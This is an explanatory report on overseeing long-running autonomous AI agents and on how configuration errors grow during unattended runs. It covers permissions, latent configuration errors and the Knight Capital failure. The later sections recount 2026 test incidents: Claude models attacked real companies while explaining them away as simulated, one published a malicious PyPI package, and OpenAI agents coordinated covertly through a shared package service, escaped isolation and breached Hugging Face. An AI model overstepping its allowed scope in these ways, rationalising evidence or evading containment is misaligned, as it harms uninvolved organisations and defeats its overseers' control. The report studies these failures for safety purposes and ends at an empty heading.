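# Human oversight of long-running autonomous AI agents and the risk of configuration errors

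## What is a long-running AI agent, and what does overseeing one mean?

An AI agent is an AI model that can act through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to use, an agent can run commands, edit files or call online services, and then act again based on the results. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Much of the evidence on how people use agents therefore comes from two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

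Agents do some of this work while a person watches, but they also work overnight, on a schedule or for days at a time, often with credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) that give access to real systems. An unattended run is a period of work during which no person follows the agent's actions as they happen. Overseeing an agent means making sure a person can find out what it is doing and stop or correct it in time.

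### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a simple cycle that is central to every agent. A person types a request. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the request with other instructions and sends the text to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a single action such as running a command. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) explains that the harness also has to manage what the model sees as a run grows longer, because a model can read only so much text at once.

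Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of an agent fixing a bug in a program's login code. The job takes four round trips. The agent makes tool calls in the first three, editing the faulty file in the third, and in the last the model only reports that the tests pass. A developer can cap the number of round trips or the money spent, and a cap of two round trips would have ended this run before the edit. Without a cap, the loop continues until the model finishes on its own. According to Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, the model then stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more information.

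After the first request, nothing in this cycle requires a person. A person takes part only where the harness makes room for one.

### Where settings enter

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a working agent as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. This notation treats behaviour as a property of the whole combination, so the same model can do more, or do more damage, when someone changes the harness or environment. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) likewise places an agent's constraints, records and control points in its harness.

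People set up these parts in several places. Instructions reach the model as text. Permissions limit what the agent may read, change or run, and software outside the model enforces them. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a scheme in which each tool can have its own permission: always allow, ask a person each time, or forbid. Credentials determine which systems will accept the agent's requests, and spending limits determine how long it can keep making them.

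Network access is another separate setting. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 unattended experiments in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Each agent could see its own working directory, a read-only dataset and a Python environment. It could reach the network only through a relay that logged the traffic and allowed only calls to the agent's own model.

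For scheduled work, a person makes most of these choices once. *Building Around the Builders* describes Claude Code's Routines feature, which saves a prompt, a set of code projects and connections to other services as a configuration. A run can then start at a set time, at another program's request or after an event in a code project, with a daily cap of five to twenty-five runs depending on the subscription. Every run uses the saved configuration, including any mistakes in it.

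### What counts as a configuration error

A configuration error is a setting that makes a system behave differently from what the people responsible for it believe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains a good candidate. In June 2026, 43% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run any command beginning with, for example, "python". Because a Python program can run other commands, this rule allows nearly everything in practice, though it looks narrow. It is a configuration error if the developer thinks it covers only a few harmless scripts, but not if they knowingly accepted the risk. Anthropic's figure does not show how many developers are in each group.

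Other kinds of fault can produce the same damage, and they call for different remedies:

- **A wrong instruction** is an error in the text that the model reads. Prime Intellect gave its agents an estimate of the random variation between training runs that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the variation for itself instead of relying on the number. An overly broad permission invites no such check, because every command simply works.
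- **A model's mistake** is a bad action under sound instructions. An Anthropic employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and the model reached for a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked it.
- **An attack** involves someone who wants the harm, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that the agent will read.

Defects in the harness are harder to classify. In April 2026 the developer and blogger Willison (2026) summarised Anthropic's explanation for two months of complaints about Claude Code. One of three causes was a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful. The cause was faulty code rather than a wrong setting, but a user could hardly have distinguished its effects from those of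 a weak model.

These causes also combine. The billing mistake would have had no effect if the agent's credentials had not allowed it to grant administrative roles, so the damage from one person's error often depends on settings that someone else chose.

### Repositories, branches and pull requests

Much of the later evidence uses terms from version control, which is how programmers track changes. A repository holds a project's files and their history. A branch is a parallel line of work within the repository, and changes to one branch don't affect the others. Merging combines one branch into another, usually the main version that people rely on. A pull request is a proposal to merge that shows the changed lines and lets others test them, comment on them, and accept or refuse them. Code-hosting services such as GitHub also offer branch protection, a set of rules on how a chosen branch may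 change.

A pull request is a natural way for an unattended agent to hand over its work. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a small computer that starts Claude Code five times a day on eight of his repositories. The agent sorts reported problems, fixes failing tests, builds features he requested the night before and opens pull requests. He reviews and merges them, and the next run starts from the merged code.

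### How a person can oversee an agent

Requiring approval before an action is the strictest form of oversight. The harness displays the pending command and waits for a yes or no, so a person can stop a plainly destructive command before it has any effect. But the prompt shows only the command, which may not reveal the problem. A command to empty a database table looks the same whether the agent's credentials lead to a test copy or to the live system. Each approval request also halts the work, and reviewers become less attentive as the prompts pile up (approval fatigue).

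A person can instead watch the agent and interrupt it. Watching can reveal patterns that no single prompt would show, such as the agent drifting from the request. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching works only if someone is there and the screen shows the problem before the harm is complete. Each agent also gets less attention when one person runs several. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro says he usually opens three or four sessions and checks in when he needs to.

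Under the third arrangement, the person does other things until a preset condition triggers an alert. The same engineer had built a tool in which a small model checked each pending action, approved the routine 90 percent and sent sensitive ones to him and his colleagues over the messaging service Slack. This saves a great deal of attention, but somebody has to foresee which conditions should trigger an alert. That person may be wrong about how the agent is configured, and is unlikely to set an alert for access to a system they think the agent cannot reach.

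The agent can also call on the human by stopping to ask a question. The evidence on how often it does so conflicts. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging, and found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted 4.5% of them. The two studies cover different users and periods, which may explain part of the gap. Neither count establishes that the agent stopped at the right moments, as Anthropic itself points out.

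Reviewing an agent's work afterwards requires the least attention during the run and allows the most careful look at the result. It suits work that waits in a pull request. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), human intervention was associated with a higher merge rate for most types of pull request, although the median exchange lasted only two rounds. But a reviewer cannot recall a sent message, recover money already spent or restore data that has no backup. A pull request also shows the changed files but not the commands the agent ran, so someone has to read the logs to find side effects. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions on its API were irreversible. At that rate, a run of a thousand actions would include about eight irreversible ones.

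### How long agents run

Most agent work is short. Anthropic measured turns in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. (The developer documentation also calls the round trips in the login example turns, but those are much smaller units.) The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

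Newer data also show that most runs are short and a few are much longer. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected up to September 2026, the median Claude Code turn took about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. In the interview study *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers usually gave agents small, well-bounded tasks when they worked on production software for businesses. One developer said a typical run took from a few dozen seconds to a minute. The runs of 15 to 25 minutes came from prototypes and expert users.

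*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours in total on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile, the daily total was about 71 hours, which is possible only because several agents run at once. In the week before, 28.6% of OpenAI users had five or more agents running at once at some point. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never ran two at once, so OpenAI's usage is at best an early sign of how others may come to use agents.

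These statistics largely leave out unattended runs, which matter most here. Anthropic's turn lengths cover interactive sessions, Johnston and colleagues exclude turns that a script started, and Baumann and colleagues remove data that appears to come from automated bots. The evidence on unattended work comes from individual cases. The Nuro engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests. Prime Intellect let its agents run for up to about eight days. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test in which models must rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code, included a run that lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. The multi-day runs took place in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside. They show that agents can keep working that long, but they provide little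 evidence of how safely agents would do so on live systems.

The "time horizon" that often appears in news about AI progress measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, defines it as the length of task, in hours of expert human work, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given probability, often 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In one MirrorCode task, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild a program almost perfectly. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer between 2 and 17 weeks, which at 40 hours a week is roughly 6 to 50 times as long. As Zhu and Cai argue, human completion time stands in for the complexity of a task, not for the time an agent can safely go unattended, and success half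 the time is well below what many uses demand.

### How supervision changes with experience

As people get used to an agent, they let it act without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without any manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

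Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in. That is plausible, but there are less flattering explanations. People who approve each action have little left to interrupt, so their interruption rate would rise once they stopped doing so, even if they were no more attentive. Experienced users may also assign harder tasks that need more correction. And because interrupting requires someone at the screen, the rate doesn't measure oversight during the hours when nobody is there.

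People also appear to be less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Both numbers are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes mislabeled them as having human involvement.

When Anthropic collected its February figures, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic found that even before the change, a quarter of interactive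 sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

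## Why does a small configuration error grow when nobody is watching?

A person working alongside an agent often catches a wrong setting by accident. For example, they might notice the name of the live database where the test copy's name should be, and stop the run after a command or two. In an unattended run, the agent keeps working with the wrong setting, and the error can do far more damage.

### How the damage grows

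The most obvious reason is that harm continues until someone notices it, which can take a long time. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 agent incidents. In one, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI detected it 54 days later. A faulty run can also look normal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 analysis of 695 agent incidents, includes cases where supervision lapsed while the system still performed as expected.

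A single setting can also affect many runs. A scheduled task that starts 25 runs a day from one saved configuration will repeat a mistake 175 times in a week. Data centres have the same problem on a larger scale. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, point out that operators often copy one configuration to thousands of machines. Spare machines and restarts usually protect against breakdowns, but they help little in this case because every copy has the same fault.

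A conventional program that cannot reach a file usually reports an error or tries again, but an agent may look for another route and so find an opening that ordinary use would never touch. In an OpenAI cybersecurity test, agents began discussing their tasks on an improvised message board that nobody had meant to give them. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one: (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47. Agents may have made many more attempts at the tasks they couldn't solve, so the ratio doesn't show that they became more reckless with each failure.

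In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of configuration in a controlled experiment. They ran 70 agents in separate containers and left half of them without a key they needed to finish. When one line of the configuration listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 blocked agents posted requests for their key, the first after 62 seconds. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running.

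Bouke writes the chance of an out-of-scope action at each step as e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent attempts one and b is the chance that the environment allows it to take effect. The environment allowed the action in 20 of the 22 incidents. That proportion is a poor guide to how often barriers hold, because blocked attempts are seldom published as incidents.

The agent learns about its environment partly from the people who set it up, so it may also share their mistaken beliefs and can't be relied on to catch them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt described the model as having no internet access. The connection was open, but neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew. A second model that monitors the agent can pick up the same error. Anthropic later found that one type of monitor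 would have missed the most serious case because the agent's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the real systems as simulated.

Finally, if the same credential can delete both the data and its backups, a single command can destroy the original and the means of restoring it. Wang and colleagues studied 72 real-world incidents and found that data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, 158 of them with confirmed harm. Neither collection shows how often such incidents occur, because nobody knows how many runs went well. This kind of damage needs no time to develop, so someone watching would have to stop the command before it ran. Late detection can still make matters worse if the service keeps deleted data for only a limited period.

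### A simple model of the harm

A rough formula combines several of these mechanisms:

Expected harm ≈ harmful actions per hour × hours to detection × loss per action × number of affected runs

The loss from a wrong setting grows the longer it goes unnoticed, even if the setting and the agent's behaviour stay the same. Suppose a wrong setting causes an agent to issue two mistaken $50 refunds an hour in each of 20 runs. If someone notices after 15 minutes, the expected loss is 2 × 0.25 × $50 × 20 = $500. If the fault begins on Friday evening and nobody looks for 60 hours, the expected loss is $120,000.

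Reliability engineers already reason this way. Google Cloud assesses risks to a service by estimating the time to detect a failure, the time to repair it, the time between failures and the effect on users. In a conference talk, Brown (2018) defined expected cost as likelihood multiplied by impact.

The formula assumes that every affected run takes harmful actions at the same steady rate, that each action does equal harm, and that all the runs stop as soon as someone detects the fault. It fits repeated small errors best. Multiplying by hours would overstate the loss from deleting a database, which can happen only once, and could understate the loss from a stolen credential, because each new system it opens may give access to others.

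The formula also assumes that the fault is already causing harm. If a fault causes harm only rarely, the chance of at least one harmful run is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of harm in one run and N is the number of runs. If p is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% over 100 runs and 63% over 10,000. A team that tests a faulty setup 100 times has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

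This calculation treats the runs as independent, but Bouke warns that a shared environment, task or model can make them fail together. In the extreme case, either every run does harm or none does. The chance of any harm then stays at one in 10,000 however many runs there are, while the expected number of harmful runs is unchanged. In its first review, Anthropic found harm in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six involved the same exercise and the same victim. That clustering is a reason to distrust any estimate that treats runs as independent.

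A longer run also gives an agent more chances to go wrong. In Bouke's model, each attempt ends the run in success, a safe stop or an out-of-scope action, or the run continues. Suppose an agent cannot complete its task within its scope, and each attempt carries a 0.1% chance of a harmful out-of-scope action and a 0.9% chance that the agent gives up. With no limit on attempts, the run ends in harm 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 10% of the time. If a person also has a 9% chance of ending the run at each attempt, the figure falls to 1%. These probabilities are invented. Bouke audited 102 agent evaluations and found none with all the published information needed to estimate the real ones.

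### Latent configuration errors

Some wrong settings do no harm for months because the program neither checks nor uses them during normal operation. Xu and colleagues call these latent configuration errors, which surface only when a rare condition makes the program use the setting.

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) suggests why it is difficult to check settings in advance. The study examined 546 real misconfigurations, 309 from a commercial storage system and 237 from four open-source systems. Depending on the system, 70.0% to 85.5% were mistakes in setting parameters. Only 38.1% to 53.7% of those mistakes clearly broke a rule about format or permitted values, which an automatic checker could catch, and the rest looked valid. In 21.7% to 57.3% of all cases, the fault involved configuration outside the system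 under study, sometimes on a different machine. Someone who reviews only an agent's own settings could easily miss such a fault, for example excessive rights on a database account.

Xu and colleagues looked for latent errors in the source code of six widely used systems, including the MySQL database and the Apache web server. They chose 182 parameters that control functions such as backup, recovery and error handling, and compared the start-up checks on each one with the code that used its value later. They then planted errors and triggered the rare conditions in which the systems used those values, for instance by killing a main server to force a switch to its standby. They found that 37 of the 182 parameters could hold a latent error. The share ranged from 4.7% in MySQL to 38.6% in HDFS, a system for storing files across many machines.

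These latent errors can be unusually damaging. At one storage company, they made up 47.6% of customers' configuration problems but 75% of the most severe ones, so they were about three times as likely to be severe as other configuration errors. These figures come from a single company and exclude wrong settings that never caused a reported problem. In another case, the web proxy Squid had the wrong file path for a program it used only when starting a new log file. It ran for days before it needed the path, then hung for more than seven hours. The fault took 48 hours to diagnose.

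The researchers' remedy was a tool that safely tries out each setting at start-up. It detected more than 75% of 58 real latent errors. But it works by provoking a failure, so it would miss an overly broad permission, which doesn't make anything fail. Agents make this limitation more serious. An open network path may stay harmless for years if ordinary programs never use it, but an agent that gets stuck on its task might try it within minutes.

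### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

One of the most expensive latent errors on record involved no AI. Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes through its automated system for sending orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and recorded its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

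Knight Capital's trading system still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterward. In July 2012 the firm installed new software that reused Power Peg's old switch. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

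From 8:01 a.m. on the day of the failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades.

People were at work and saw that something was wrong. Senior staff watched huge positions build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the flow of orders. The main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. While trading continued, engineers tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven correctly updated servers, but this activated the old function there too.

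The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. Harm can continue well after somebody sees the first sign of it, so the delay should be measured up to the point when the harm stops. OpenAI received an alert about agents scanning its research network on 27 June 2026, and the on-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop.

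Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011 because a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### Are these just ordinary software failures?

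Knight's losses support the view that unattended agents pose no new problem. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, security consultant Daniel Card calls agents "basically just computer programs" whose actions people can observe and block. If he is right, companies mainly need to take precautions they already know, such as keeping test systems separate from live ones.

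The best evidence for this view comes from Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt reported incidents offline and paired nearly all of them with a control that lacked only the suspected cause. In one pair, the agent's software tests used the live database, while in the control they used a temporary one. Agents built on five models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard present, and in at most 1% without it. Of the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker.

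In most runs with the hazard present, the agents did no harm. This makes the risk harder to find by testing. A single test on a copy would expose a fixed script that erases a live database, because the script does the same thing every time, but an agent may pass several tests and fail the next. The rate of harm also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 reconstructions that the team could run with it, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

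Late detection, copied settings and backups that the same command can affect all predate AI agents. So do false beliefs about a system. Knight's staff, for example, thought all eight servers had the new software. Agents add a new problem because they can explain away evidence that should correct a false belief. Anthropic at first described its test incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but after further analysis it concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that they were attacking real systems.

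The search for other routes depends most on the agent. Older software can switch to a backup route only if a programmer has provided one. Knight's system repeated one faulty routine, and would not have found another way to trade if the exchanges had refused its orders. An agent can combine tools and credentials in ways nobody listed beforehand. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, told ITPro that the risk rises "dramatically" when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and walks away. He offered no measurement, but the OpenAI message board fits his warning. Whoever configures an unattended agent therefore has to consider everything a setting lets the agent reach, including systems the task should never need.

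## What happened when AI test environments failed to isolate the agents?

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had intended to keep the agents off the internet, but a configuration error at Anthropic left a connection open, and the agents at OpenAI broke through the isolation. OpenAI's test continued after an early alert.

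### Anthropic's open connection

Before it releases its models, Anthropic tests how well they can attack computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve secret text, called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises in which the incidents took place. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left that access open. The prompts also failed to specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, Claude ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products.

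Anthropic searched for cases like this only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. It began reviewing its records on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

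Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other case as severe.

The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work by a single agent.

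In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by creating a conflict between two network addresses. The task was now impossible, and the model tried to quit, but a separate configuration error in Anthropic's harness stopped the quit command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, which anyone following the run would have seen. Between attempts, it found a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. It nearly always described such machines as part of the exercise, and only 1% of its reasoning steps raised the possibility that they were not. The run ended when the model had used up its text budget.

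Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. Irregular had given its fictional target almost the same name as this company, and the model found the real one online after failing to get the flag from the fictional one. The model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. It downloaded the users' email addresses, copied chat histories, deleted an account, and found accounts that other AI runs had probably left behind. That attack ended when the company's server stopped responding.

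Anthropic is most concerned about the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. The model had settled on this plan by about action 70. At action 82 it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, then decided it was probably in a simulation. It needed about 1,300 more actions to publish the package, so a person would have had hours to intervene. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that check new software. One of the firms leaked a credential, which the model used to enter that firm's live database. The model took the firms' scanners for scripted characters in the exercise. PyPI's automated security removed the package in less than an hour, but the model carried on and was preparing another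 when the session timed out.

An unreleased research model lost its target machine when the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, ran a long series of checks on whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. This was the only one of the seven runs that ended because the model realised its target was real.

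Two cases fall outside these four incidents. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The other case involved an overly broad permission. According to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, which cites Bloomberg, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out test tasks on randomly chosen websites. Anthropic had barred it from creating accounts or buying things, but had not properly restricted form submissions. The model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and filed 20 US visa applications. Anthropic discovered this only in late September, when it rechecked the test results.

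### Was the setting or the model at fault?

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in how the models themselves were disposed to act. It reasonably argued that cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so a model told it has no internet access might well mistake a real server for a simulated one. The company was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, had stopped of its own accord.

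On 9 September, Anthropic revised this view. It still blamed the open connection, but it also found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed.

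Part of the new evidence came from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original run's tool calls, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for the research model, at 66% against 31% while it was testing its surroundings.

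This comparison cannot distinguish a biased model from one relying on its instructions. The fresh copies saw the results without the earlier context, which presumably included the false statement that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that statement would interpret the same evidence differently.

### The resampling experiments

Resampling gives better evidence of whether a model's stated belief drove its behaviour. The researchers cut off the transcript of a run at a chosen action and change something in it, such as the evidence in the last tool result. They then let the model continue from there many times and count how often it takes the harmful action. If changing the evidence changes what the model says but not what it does, its stated belief was probably not driving its behaviour.

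Anthropic ran these experiments on three of the four incidents, leaving out the January one. The main results were:

| Model | Change to the transcript | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | It acted outside the test about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
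| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope | It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Research model | None, restarting where it had originally stopped | It backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
| Research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | It never backed off |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It engaged the real system in 67% of replays, against 69% without the record |
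| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system forbidding access | It engaged the system in 23% of replays, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It left the system alone |

The results for Mythos 5 are the hardest to reconcile with an honest mistake. At the point where it was about to commit to its plan, signs that the target was a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. Only an unmistakable statement that the target was real deterred it. The model seems to have needed near certainty that it would harm strangers before it stopped, whereas a careful person would stop at a serious possibility.

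Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so more proof of that didn't change its behavior, but telling it that it lacked permission did. A sentence in the prompt listing the permitted systems might therefore have prevented its attack. In July, Anthropic thought such a sentence would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether.

The research model's decision to stop now looks partly like luck. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of doing so within 100 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. If they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

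The model was much more willing to stop when it had an approved way to do so. In another replay, Anthropic gave it a command for ending the task and told it that it could use the command without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Opus 4.6 had looked for such an exit in January and found it broken. A working quit command might therefore have prevented some of the harm, and it is far easier to provide than a better-behaved model.

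Resampling does not show how often a model would go wrong from a fresh start, which Anthropic tried to measure separately in simulations. A replay starts from a transcript that may already contain hours of questionable behaviour, and the scope reminder's fading effect suggests that Mythos 5 tended to continue whatever it was already doing. In longer replays, another Claude model generated responses in place of the outside systems. Language models also graded most of the results, and Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

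Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal activity, and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. The company considers these results inconclusive.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stressed that no model had decided to break out. That fairly describes how the models reached the internet, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all of the incidents. But the open connection does not explain why the models kept going for hours as the evidence mounted. The resampling results suggest that an agent's own judgement is a poor backup when someone has misconfigured its environment.

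So far this is mostly Anthropic's assessment of its own models. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement ran for an initial eight weeks and allowed for an extension. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Two other METR reports on Anthropic cover different ground. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's August risk report. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its research is also separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

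### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI's test agents had no direct connection to the internet. They could install software only through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted inside its research network, and many workloads used the same credential for it. OpenAI meant this credential to give access to software packages, but it also let agents write files that other agents could read. In May, agents in training runs began using it to leave each other requests for help, which required no hacking.

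By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym exploited another flaw that let them turn the shared credential into administrator access.

The alert came the next day, 27 June. Responders traced the network scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The alert may have looked less serious than it was because network scanning is normal in a hacking test. The agents kept their access for another week, until their traffic knocked the service out late on 4 July.

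This time the responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the compromised service offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable paths. The tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The staff who handled the June alert had already seen the board.

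The repairs closed the holes the agents had used, but all the agents still shared one package service. On 8 July the agents found a new way to leave messages there and got back onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories.

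Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network led to a new investigation. A day later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym runs, 23 days after the June alert and a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

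### What METR found

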